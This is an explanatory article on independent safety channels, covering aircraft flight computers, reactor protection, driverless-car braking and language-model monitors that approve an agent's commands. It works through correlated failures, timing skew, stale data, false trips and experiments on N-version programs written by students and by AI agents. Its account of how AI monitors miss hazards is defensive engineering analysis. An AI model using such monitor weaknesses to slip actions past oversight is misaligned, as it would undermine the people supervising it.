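# Independent safety channels in AI systems and how differences in timing make them fail

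## What is an independent safety channel, and why does an AI system need one?

An independent safety channel is a separately built part of a system that monitors the part doing the main job and can raise an alarm, block an action or take over. Aircraft and nuclear plants have had such channels for decades, and engineers now add them to AI systems too. A driverless car may have a simple emergency braking system alongside the AI that steers it, and a company may use one language model to check the commands another proposes.

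A channel is a complete path from input to decision or action that can work without the other paths. The primary channel normally does the job. A monitor watches the primary channel and can raise an alarm or block an action, but it cannot do the job itself. A backup can do the job in place of the primary channel, and the transfer of control to it is called a takeover. Engineers try to give the channels diversity, meaning deliberate differences in team, method, data, code or hardware, to avoid coincident failure. In a coincident failure, two or more channels fail on the same input or at the same moment, often through a common cause such as a shared power supply.

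Channels that share little may work from different times and different pictures of the world, and can then defeat one another even though each is working correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use the term "system failure" for accidents that come from unexpected interactions among parts that all meet their requirements. Their examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France 447, though some such accidents also began with a faulty part.

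### Why testing cannot certify an AI component

One reason to guard an AI system from outside is that testing can't practically show a failure rate as low as aviation requires. Aviation rules require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the whole working life of all aircraft of a type. That life is about 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of some 90 minutes each, so the tolerable rate is around 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a system runs for *n* hours of testing without a failure, and the testers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failure is only about even. Evidence for a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would therefore take around 10⁹ hours of testing, or 115,000 years. With a thousand copies running in parallel, testing would still take more than a century.

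Cars may need something similar. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby think it plausible that the public will want driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than that, which would make them about as safe as aircraft, or safer.

Aircraft can still be certified because testing is only part of the evidence. Engineers know how the software works, and they examine the design until they have good reason to believe that few or no faults remain. Given that prior confidence, they can use conservative Bayesian inference to predict about 10*n* more hours without failure after *n* failure-free hours. A new aircraft type might need confidence for only 10⁵ hours in its first year, when few are flying, so 10⁴ hours of failure-free testing is enough. Each year of service without failure then supports the prediction for the next.

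Developers lose the prior confidence when a component is built by machine learning, because training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights by trial, and nobody can yet read from those weights why the component behaves as it does in all circumstances. They have to rely on tests, and they can never run enough of them. Finding and fixing faults one by one may not help much either. Bloomfield and Rushby compare a system with 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million uses, with a system that has 100,000 faults, each of which appears once in 100 billion. Both fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the developers of the first system will have met all of its faults, while the developers of the second will have met about 1% of theirs. Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to resemble the second system.

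They propose checking the circumstances that actually arise while the system runs. They call the part that does this a guard, and it is either a monitor or a backup, depending on its powers. If the guard is simple enough to certify by conventional means, the safety argument can rest on it, however opaque the AI is. Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft under AI control that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. Its guard uses no machine learning. A conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system overrides the AI at the boundary.

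Guarding a car is much harder, because the guard needs information about what is on the road. If it gets that information from the primary channel, it will also miss any pedestrian the primary channel misses. A separate radar with emergency braking avoids this problem but covers only some of the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current automatic braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

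They therefore suggest layers like those in a nuclear plant, which has an operational control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range while it runs, and a shutdown system. The claim that the plant is dependable depends on the shutdown system, and the limitation system makes shutdowns rarer. In a car, an AI primary channel and a different, safety-focused AI channel would handle nearly everything, with a conventionally built emergency function as backup.

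The part of this argument about testing is hard to dispute. The part about guards holds fully only where a conventional guard can sense the hazard and has a safe response to it, and the argument includes no measurements of how well guarded AI systems perform. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) also calls the alignment of opaque models intractable, which a two-page position paper can hardly establish. One can accept its case for external guards without accepting that claim. Protections trained into a model depend on the model's own representation of the world, so they make poor candidates for an independent channel even if they prevent many failures.

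### Four ways to arrange the channels

In a voting arrangement, several channels check the same condition, and the system acts when enough of them agree. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a feature of this kind in BMW's Personal Pilot L3, an automated driving system. Software computes a separate safety constraint from each sensor channel's data. If the car violates two or more of these constraints, the system switches to a safe fallback trajectory. A single faulty sensor therefore cannot trigger the switch by itself, and the system can still switch when one sensor detects nothing, as long as two others work.

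In Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft, computers and electrical signals carry the pilot's orders to the movable surfaces on the wings and tail. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, explains that each flight control computer is two computers side by side, running different software. The command channel moves the surface and the monitoring channel checks it. A comparator declares a fault when their outputs differ by too much for too long, and relays then disconnect the whole computer from the aircraft. Both channels are disconnected because disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong. Their software is written differently because the same mistake in both channels would produce no disagreement.

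A computer that has gone silent sends no wrong commands, but the aircraft still has to be controlled, so Airbus gives the primary computer backups. On the A340-600, a computer called PRIM1 normally controls pitch, the nose-up and nose-down movement. If it fails, PRIM2 takes over, followed by a secondary computer, SEC1. The backups are always powered and take over almost instantly, with little or no jerk. The secondary computers also run simpler software than the primary ones. On one A320 flight, an air-conditioning failure overheated both computers of the more elaborate type, and Traverse and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that having a second type kept the system available. However, a backup must be synchronized with the system it is to take over, and the first Space Shuttle launch was delayed in 1981 because a backup computer was out of sync.

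The newest arrangement is a guard that approves an agent's actions. An agent is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by issuing commands. For example, an agent that maintains a company's servers might propose to delete a folder. A second model receives the proposed command and a description of the server and returns "allow" or "block", and the command runs only if it is allowed. The second model is a monitor because it can stop the deletion but cannot maintain the servers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses the same arrangement for driverless cars, where a monitor receives the car's state, history and proposed trajectory, and either allows the trajectory or intervenes.

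A telecoms practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said that separate AI systems should produce the guardrails and the thing they guard, much as a programmer should not be the only tester of their own code. The principle is sensible, but it is one practitioner's view and has no failure rates to support it. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and say that an AI-based checker should be both diverse from the system it monitors and demonstrably more reliable. Greater reliability is difficult to demonstrate because the checker is also built with machine learning, so the same arithmetic of testing applies to it.

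A second example, after the agent with its approving model, is a driverless vehicle with a separate braking channel. The primary channel uses cameras, radar and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) to plan the whole drive. The braking channel has its own forward radar and conventional software, and can only brake. Even so, Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the primary channel may correctly calculate that a manoeuvre is safe and still have to choose a worse one, because the better one would trigger the emergency brakes.

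### Missed hazards and false trips

A safety channel can miss a hazard, or it can make a false trip, declaring a fault when there is no danger. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose the primary channel correctly identifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the braking channel detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. Its designers could make it wait for stronger evidence, but then it would also brake later for a child.

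How much a false trip matters depends on whether the system can stop safely. A train can halt, and a reactor can shut down. An unnecessary reactor shutdown is disruptive and expensive, but it is far better than a missed hazard. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it goes to a predefined safe state when something fails. Designers of such a system can let the safety channel trip at the slightest doubt. An aircraft in the air cannot simply halt, so it has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) notes that availability is crucial for fail-operational systems.

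Airbus has built both kinds. In the early 1980s, its A310 used digital computers for the slats, flaps and spoilers, which are auxiliary surfaces on the wing. Those computers could never be allowed to move a surface the wrong way, but they could stop working, because losing them only gave the crew more work. From the A320 on, computers controlled all the surfaces, and the system had to be available in all circumstances. Each computer still shuts itself off when its two halves disagree, so the aircraft has several to keep the system available. The A340-600 has four computers, any one of which can control pitch. Three would meet the safety objectives, and the fourth allows the aircraft to take off with one already out of order.

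A false trip in one of those computers leaves the aircraft with one fewer spare. But if the same harmless condition tripped all four, the aircraft would lose computer control of pitch even though none of them was broken.

Cars fall somewhere in between. After a fault, a car usually aims for a "minimal risk condition", such as being stopped on the road shoulder, and it must keep sensing and steering until it gets there. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the fail-safe manoeuvre might itself cause a collision. Safety after a fault also depends on when and how the car stops, according to work by Lee and colleagues cited in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026). So an unnecessary emergency stop in the fast lane is a hazard. Stopping the server agent is also safe in some cases and harmful in others.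 If the second model wrongly blocks the deletion of a folder, little is lost, but if it wrongly blocks the last step of a repair while the company's database is offline, the database stays offline.

### Clocks, cycles and stale data

A digital channel works in repeated processing cycles rather than continuously. In each cycle, it reads its inputs, computes and sends an output. An electronic clock inside the channel sets when each cycle begins. Channels are synchronous if they run in step on a shared time signal, and asynchronous if each runs on its own clock.

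Suppose the driverless vehicle is moving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry. For simplicity, assume both channels read the same radar and call for braking after two readings in a row under 47 metres. Each channel takes a reading every 100 milliseconds (ms) and needs 80 ms to compute its output. Their clocks are separate, and the braking channel happens to start each cycle 60 ms after the primary.

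| Time of reading | Channel | Distance read | Readings in a row under 47 m | Output, 80 ms later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Primary | 50.0 m | 0 | Drive on |
| 60 ms | Braking | 48.8 m | 0 | Drive on |
| 100 ms | Primary | 48.0 m | 0 | Drive on |
| 160 ms | Braking | 46.8 m | 1 | Drive on |
| 200 ms | Primary | 46.0 m | 1 | Drive on |
| 260 ms | Braking | 44.8 m | 2 | Brake (at 340 ms) |
| 300 ms | Primary | 44.0 m | 2 | Brake (at 380 ms) |

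The two channels perform the same step 60 ms apart, and this delay is called the skew. Because of it, the channels' latest distance readings sometimes differ by 1.2 metres, even though the radar is accurate and both channels read it correctly. A comparator with a tolerance of one metre would declare a fault if it didn't wait to see whether the difference persisted.

The running count of low readings is state, which is information a channel keeps from earlier inputs and uses in its next decision. At 180 ms, the braking channel's count is one and the primary channel's is zero. Because the next decision depends on the count as well as the new reading, a brief difference in timing can affect later decisions.

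Latency is the time a channel takes to respond to an event. The lorry comes within 47 metres at 150 ms. The braking channel has a latency of 190 ms and the primary channel has a latency of 230 ms, so for 40 ms the braking channel calls for braking while the primary channel calls for driving on. A comparator that compared the channels' outputs during those 40 ms would make a false trip.

By the time the primary's output arrives, its last reading is 80 ms old and the vehicle is up to 1.6 metres closer to the lorry. Data is stale if it was correct when read but no longer describes the world when used. The error is small in the car but can be much larger for the server agent, whose approving model may take several seconds. Suppose the model reads the folder when it is empty, and another program saves the day's invoices there before the model approves the deletion. The deletion then destroys the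 invoices, even though the approval was correct for the folder as the model read it.

A shared time signal would remove the disagreement in the table, because both channels would read the radar at the same times, keep the same count and call for braking together. But both would then depend on that signal, so a fault in it could stop them both.

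## How much protection does a second channel add?

Two channels that each miss a hazard once in a hundred times will both miss it only once in ten thousand times if, and only if, their failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one makes a failure of the other neither more nor less likely. Real channels rarely meet that condition, and even a small correlation removes most of the gain expected from the second channel.

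### What correlation does to the gain

Call each occasion on which a channel has to act a demand. Let X₁ be 1 if the first channel fails on a demand and 0 if it works, and define X₂ in the same way for the second channel. Over many demands, X₁ averages p₁, the first channel's chance of failure, and X₂ averages p₂. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only when both channels fail, so its average is the chance of a coincident failure. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It follows that

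P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(X₁, X₂).

The correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with chance p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p), so the formula becomes

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + r √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ).

If both channels fail on 1% of demands, the square root is 0.0099, and the results are as follows.

| Correlation *r* | Both channels fail | Reduction compared with one channel | Chance that the second fails if the first has failed |
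|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 times | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9 times | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2 times | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | none | 100% |

A second channel is still useful when failures are correlated. Even at *r* = 0.5, it halves the number of missed hazards. But the system will miss 50 times as many hazards as a designer would predict by multiplying the two failure rates.

Making the channels more reliable doesn't solve the problem if their failures remain correlated. Suppose both channels improve until they fail on only 0.1% of demands, while *r* stays at 0.1. If they failed independently, the pair would fail 1,000 times less often than one channel, but the actual gain is about 10 times. For two equal channels with a positive correlation, the gain can never exceed 1/*r*, however reliable each channel becomes. A negative correlation would help, but it can only be slight when failures are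 rare. Two channels that each fail 1% of the time cannot have a correlation below about −0.01, the value at which they never fail together.

Engineers of physical plant often describe the same effect with a beta factor, or common-cause factor, which is the chance that, when one channel has failed, the others have failed too because of a common cause. For two equal channels that rarely fail, it is close to *r*. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites a 1981 British study that had some data for beta factors between 0.07 and 0.4. In a pair where either channel is enough, a beta factor of 0.07 would limit the gain to about 14 times, and one of 0.4 would limit it to 2.5 times. The study also gives the example of a system that needs two of its three components and may fail on no more than 0.1% of demands. Each component could fail on up to 1.8% of demands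 if failures were independent, but on only 0.5% with realistic common causes.

A beta factor measured on one generation of equipment may not hold for the next. If engineers improve each channel mainly by removing the faults unique to it, shared faults make up a larger share of those that remain. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether this happens. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in software, where debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse.

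### Why separately written programs fail together

Two computers can stop at once because they share a power supply, but two programs can also fail on the same input even if their programmers never met. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proposed that this happens because some inputs are hard for all programmers to handle correctly.

Their model starts from all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification. The difficulty of an input *x*, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that fail on it. If two programs are chosen independently at random, the chance that both fail on a particular input is θ(x) × θ(x), so their failures are independent as long as the input is fixed.

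In use, however, the inputs vary. Write E for the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each arises. One program fails with probability E[θ], and both fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what independence would give. The variance term can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. If the first program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the second program is more likely to fail too. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

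The effect can be much larger than that. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible demands.

| Demand | How often it arises | Share of programs that fail on it | Adds to one program's failure rate | Adds to a pair's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 60% | 0.24% | 0.144% |
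| 4 | 0.45% | 70% | 0.315% | 0.2205% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% | 0.015% | 0.0045% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.58% | 0.37% |

If the two channels failed independently, the pair's failure rate would be 0.0034%, about 110 times lower than the actual rate. In the earlier formula, *r* is about 0.64. Nearly all the coincident failures come from demands 3 and 4, which are rare but cause most programs to fail.

A low failure rate therefore doesn't show that programs fail independently. Programs that almost never fail can still fail together if their few failures all occur on the same hard inputs. This result is an average over all the pairs of programs that teams might produce, so a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs without refuting the model.

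Eckhardt and Lee also calculated what happens when an odd number of programs vote and the majority wins. They had no data on how difficult the inputs were, so they assumed that about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and that each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. Under these assumptions, five programs were about 100 times more reliable than one, but they would have been more than 100,000 times more reliable if the programs had failed independently. The system needed 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

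Adding programs to a majority vote can make a system less reliable, and in one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples every added program does. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a larger panel is more likely to have a wrong majority on that input. A pair of channels that can each act alone avoids this problem, at least for missed hazards, because it misses a hazard only when both channels miss it.

### Using different methods

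Eckhardt and Lee's programs differ only because different people happened to write them. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), considered what happens if the two teams have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for the other. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA(x) and θB(x), and the same reasoning gives

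P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

With two different kinds of channel, the variance term becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose half the obstacles a driverless vehicle meets are poorly lit, and its camera channel misses 1.8% of these while its radar channel misses 0.2%. The other half stand next to metal barriers that interfere with the radar, and the two rates are reversed. Each channel misses 1% of obstacles overall, but both miss the same obstacle only 0.0036% of the time, compared with 0.01% if their misses were independent. Two separately built camera channels would both miss 0.0164% of obstacles.

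Mixing methods is likely to be a good choice even when the covariance is positive. The square (θA − θB)² is never negative, so 2θAθB is never more than θA² + θB². Averaging both sides shows that a mixed pair's failure probability is at most the mean of the failure probabilities of a pair built with method A alone and a pair built with method B alone. If those two pairs would be equally reliable, the mixed pair is at least as reliable as either. But if method A is much better than method B, two channels built with A may be the better choice.

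Littlewood worked through invented failure data for two types of component. A mixed pair failed on 6.6% of demands, compared with 9.1% and 7.6% for the two single-type pairs. Mixing types helped, but the mixed pair still failed more than twice as often as the 2.9% expected if its components failed independently.

Diversity also has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements, and such mistakes can affect every version.

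The larger difficulty with both models is that nobody can supply the numbers they need for a new system. Estimating how hard an input is requires running it on many independently written programs, and a real project can afford only two or three. The models show why multiplying failure rates is wrong, but they cannot be used to calculate how often a particular pair will fail together. Experiments with many versions have, however, measured the correlation directly.

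### A complex channel and a simple one

Multiplication is legitimate in one arrangement. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops the argument from one author's work assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software was free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler. Either system can shut down the reactor.

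Channel A is complex and channel B is simple. B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that no design fault will ever make it fail on a critical demand. Let *a* be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and let *b* be the chance that B is not perfect.

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would have acted.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A fails. The system's chance of failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
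3. Whether B is perfect is a fact about B as a whole, and it is the same on every demand. Learning that A has just failed on this demand therefore reveals nothing about it. The two events are independent, and the chance of both is at most *a* × *b*.

The third step would fail if *b* were B's failure rate. B is more likely to fail on a harder demand, so a failure of A would make a failure of B more likely, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Whether B is perfect, however, doesn't depend on the demand.

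In practice nobody knows *a* and *b* exactly, and the people assessing the system have to estimate them. Their two estimates may be linked. If A fails in testing, for example, they may begin to suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B as well. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C for faults common to both channels, and assuming that such a fault makes the system certain to fail. Now let *a* and *b* stand for the assessors' estimates. The bound becomes

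P(system fails) ≤ C + a × b.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and cautious value for C, with 10⁻³ for *a* and 10⁻² for *b*. The product of *a* and *b* is 10⁻⁵, and adding C gives a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one demand in 50,000. Channel A alone would fail 50 times as often. So even 99% confidence that B is perfect, which is modest for a very simple device, gives a large gain.

Improving the channels further soon stops helping. If *a* and *b* both fall to 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but C keeps the total at about 10⁻⁵. British nuclear assessors have a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ on such claims about common causes, since some doubt about the requirements will always remain. Littlewood and Rushby also describe a way to avoid setting a value for C. Someone who is 95% sure that *a* is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that *b* is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% sure that the system's failure probability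 is below 10⁻⁸, because the two bounds multiply while the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%.

The weakest part of this estimate is *b*, the probability that channel B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody had experience of assigning such a probability, and that their 10⁻² was a deliberately cautious guess. Evidence for that figure would include a precise specification of what B must do, a mathematical proof that B does it, and final tests in which B never fails. A single failure in those tests would invalidate the figure, and the engineers would have to replace the channel.

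The derivation does not depend on how A works, so A can be an AI system as long as someone can estimate its failure rate under realistic conditions. The guard that keeps an unmanned aircraft inside a block of airspace is a natural candidate for B. A language model that approves another model's commands is not a candidate, because nobody can credibly claim that the approving model is perfect. For two language models, the calculation still needs the covariance of their failures.

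### The cost of false trips

The calculations so far have counted only missed hazards. When either channel can stop the system, either can also make a false trip, and Littlewood and Rushby extend their argument to cover this. Their estimate of the total risk per year has three parts:

- the cost of a missed hazard × the number of demands per year × (C + a × b);
- the cost of a false trip by A × the number of false trips A makes per year;
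- the cost of a false trip by B × the number an imperfect B would make per year × the chance that B is imperfect in this respect.

Only the first part depends on the number of demands. A reactor may almost never need an emergency shutdown, but its protection system checks whether one is needed many times a second, and each check could cause a false trip.

Suppose a real demand comes once every ten years. With the probabilities above, adding B reduces missed hazards from one every 10,000 years to one every 500,000 years. If B also makes one false trip every ten years, it causes about 1,000 false trips for each missed hazard it prevents. Those false trips are well worth accepting in a reactor, but not in a system that cannot stop safely.

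False trips also add up as designers add monitors. If each of *n* monitors wrongly objects to a harmless action with probability *f*, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With *f* at 1%, five monitors block 4.9% of harmless actions and 20 monitors block 18%. Long tasks have the same effect. If the agent that maintains a company's servers issues 100 harmless commands during a repair, a monitor that wrongly blocks 1% of such commands will interrupt 63% of repairs at least once. Adding a second monitor of the same kind raises the figure to 87%.

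Correlation between two monitors lowers their combined rate of false trips. The chance that at least one trips is the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both trip, so the total falls when their false trips overlap. If each monitor has a 1% chance of a false trip, the total is 1.99% when they are independent and about 1.5% when their correlation, *r*, is 0.5. However, the same correlation makes the pair miss more hazards together.

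Designers can also choose how many monitors have to agree. Suppose each monitor misses 1% of hazards and trips falsely on 1% of harmless actions, and all errors are independent.

| Rule for stopping the system | Missed hazards | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two can stop it | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

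The last rule is the reason for voting arrangements like BMW's. Its two small figures assume that the monitors are independent. A correlation between the monitors would raise both figures, so the rule may not solve the problem as fully as it appears to.

A monitor that works perfectly can still make a dangerous false trip if it checks the wrong thing. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on one of the aircraft's data connections treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor raised the alarm, the connection reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while during the recovery. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers had specified, so a higher probability of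 perfection would not have helped. They conclude that this system probably shouldn't have had such a monitor.

### The part that chooses between channels

Two channels often need a third part, such as a comparator or a switch. If that part fails, both channels may be useless. Let *s* be the chance that the switch fails on a demand. The system then fails with probability

s + (1 − s) × P(both fail).

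If two independent channels each fail on 1% of demands, a switch that fails on 0.1% of demands raises the system's failure rate from 0.01% to 0.11%. A correlation of 0.1 between the channels' failures would raise it by about the same amount. The switch has to be much more reliable than either channel, or it will cause most of the system's failures. Eckhardt and Lee avoided the issue by assuming a perfect voter, and Littlewood and Rushby's argument for two channels requires as little coordinating machinery between the channels as possible.

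Shared parts that come before the channels have the same effect. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from sensor data. That software had no diverse backup.

On 8 February 2005, the logic for choosing between channels caused an emergency on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. Two of its four engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the healthier one was supposed to send the commands. Both had known faults. The one that the system rated healthier calculated the right commands but could not send them to the pumps.

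A separate device also measured the fuel levels and could warn when they were low. The aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this was probably meant to prevent false alarms, since a working fuel computer had more sensor data and could measure the levels better. The same mistaken test of a fuel computer's health therefore disabled both the pumping and the low-fuel warning. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended that the separate device should always be able to trigger the warning. If it gave a false alarm, the pilots would probably lose only the time they spent on their standard checks for a fuel fault.

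## Do independently built programs and AI models fail independently?

Separately built programs fail on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance, and so do different AI models. Researchers have measured this in programs written by students and by AI agents, in answers to exam questions, and in safeguards around a language model. Voting among several programs still prevented many failures, but far fewer than it would have if the programs had failed independently.

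### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the versions take a majority vote on every input. Its supporters assumed that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test that assumption.

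Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write the decision software for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes, checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and then decides whether to launch an interceptor. Twenty-seven students each wrote a version in Pascal, with instructions not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests. They generated new tests for each version because a shared set might have filtered out common faults.

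Each accepted version then ran on one million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Each input represented an unusual radar event, so Knight and Leveson estimated that the million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of use.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1%. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and eight failed at once on two of those.

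Some pairs failed together much more often than average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, even though it failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall. The correlation *r* between their failures is about 0.59.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and in their preliminary analysis about half involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do when it is 180 degrees. The students gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone.

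Two programs can share a mistake and still rarely fail together. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, many coincident failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. The number of shared mistakes is therefore a poor measure of how often programs fail together.

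### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that the programs were too small and poorly tested, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment in which six programs, each written in a different language, had 82 faults removed before acceptance. Only one pair of those faults was identical.

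Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults and had not published how often their programs failed together. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. Researchers in a separate experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities, had tested the hypothesis that programs fail independently and rejected it. One of the critics had taken part in that experiment.

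The reply is convincing on independence, because two experiments had measured coincident failures and the critics had no such measurements. The critics had a better point about whether the result generalizes, since most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience and the programs were at most about a thousand lines long. Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other programs. However, one of their most experienced programmers, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with those of other students.

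The two sides disagreed less about whether diversity is useful. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, while three programs taking a majority vote failed on 0.004%, roughly 17 times less often. Voting reduced the failure rate of the NASA programs by a factor of about 30, from 0.6% to 0.02%. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on N-version programming for the one-in-a-billion failure rate that aviation requires, but they did not claim it was useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at failure rates that low.

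### Programs written by AI agents

N-version programming remained rare partly because several teams cost several times as much as one. AI agents that write code remove most of that cost. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) therefore repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. It kept the original specification, the 200 acceptance tests, the million random inputs and the definition of failure.

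They used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 language models between them. Each combination of agent and model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, which made 69 configurations. Twelve produced no usable program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that gave a wrong answer in the acceptance tests. They ran the other 48 programs on the million inputs.

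Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Among the rest, two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if they failed independently. The table compares this result with that for the students' programs. The expected figures for three programs voting are calculated from each program's published failure rate.

| | Students (1986) | AI agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
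| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures per million, one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |
| The same if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The students' programs failed together ten times as often as expected, and the agents' programs 3.7 times as often. This count treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which sixteen fail, so the lower figure does not show that the agents were more diverse. Ron and colleagues also compared the 21 programs that failed at least once, two at a time. In 121 of the 210 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That number is possible only if 16 of the programs all failed on one identical set of inputs, apparently the same 419 inputs.

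Voting cannot help when two of the three voters come from such a group. Three programs picked at random from the 48 have a 25% chance of including at least two of those 16. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible triples. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for triples, and 68% of the triples (11,844) never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

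Much of the improvement in the average comes from one program, which failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. Voting is very effective against such an outlier because the other two programs in a triple outvote it, and no triple failed more than 419 times. This helps someone who cannot tell in advance which program is bad, but voting does little about the mistake that a third of the programs shared.

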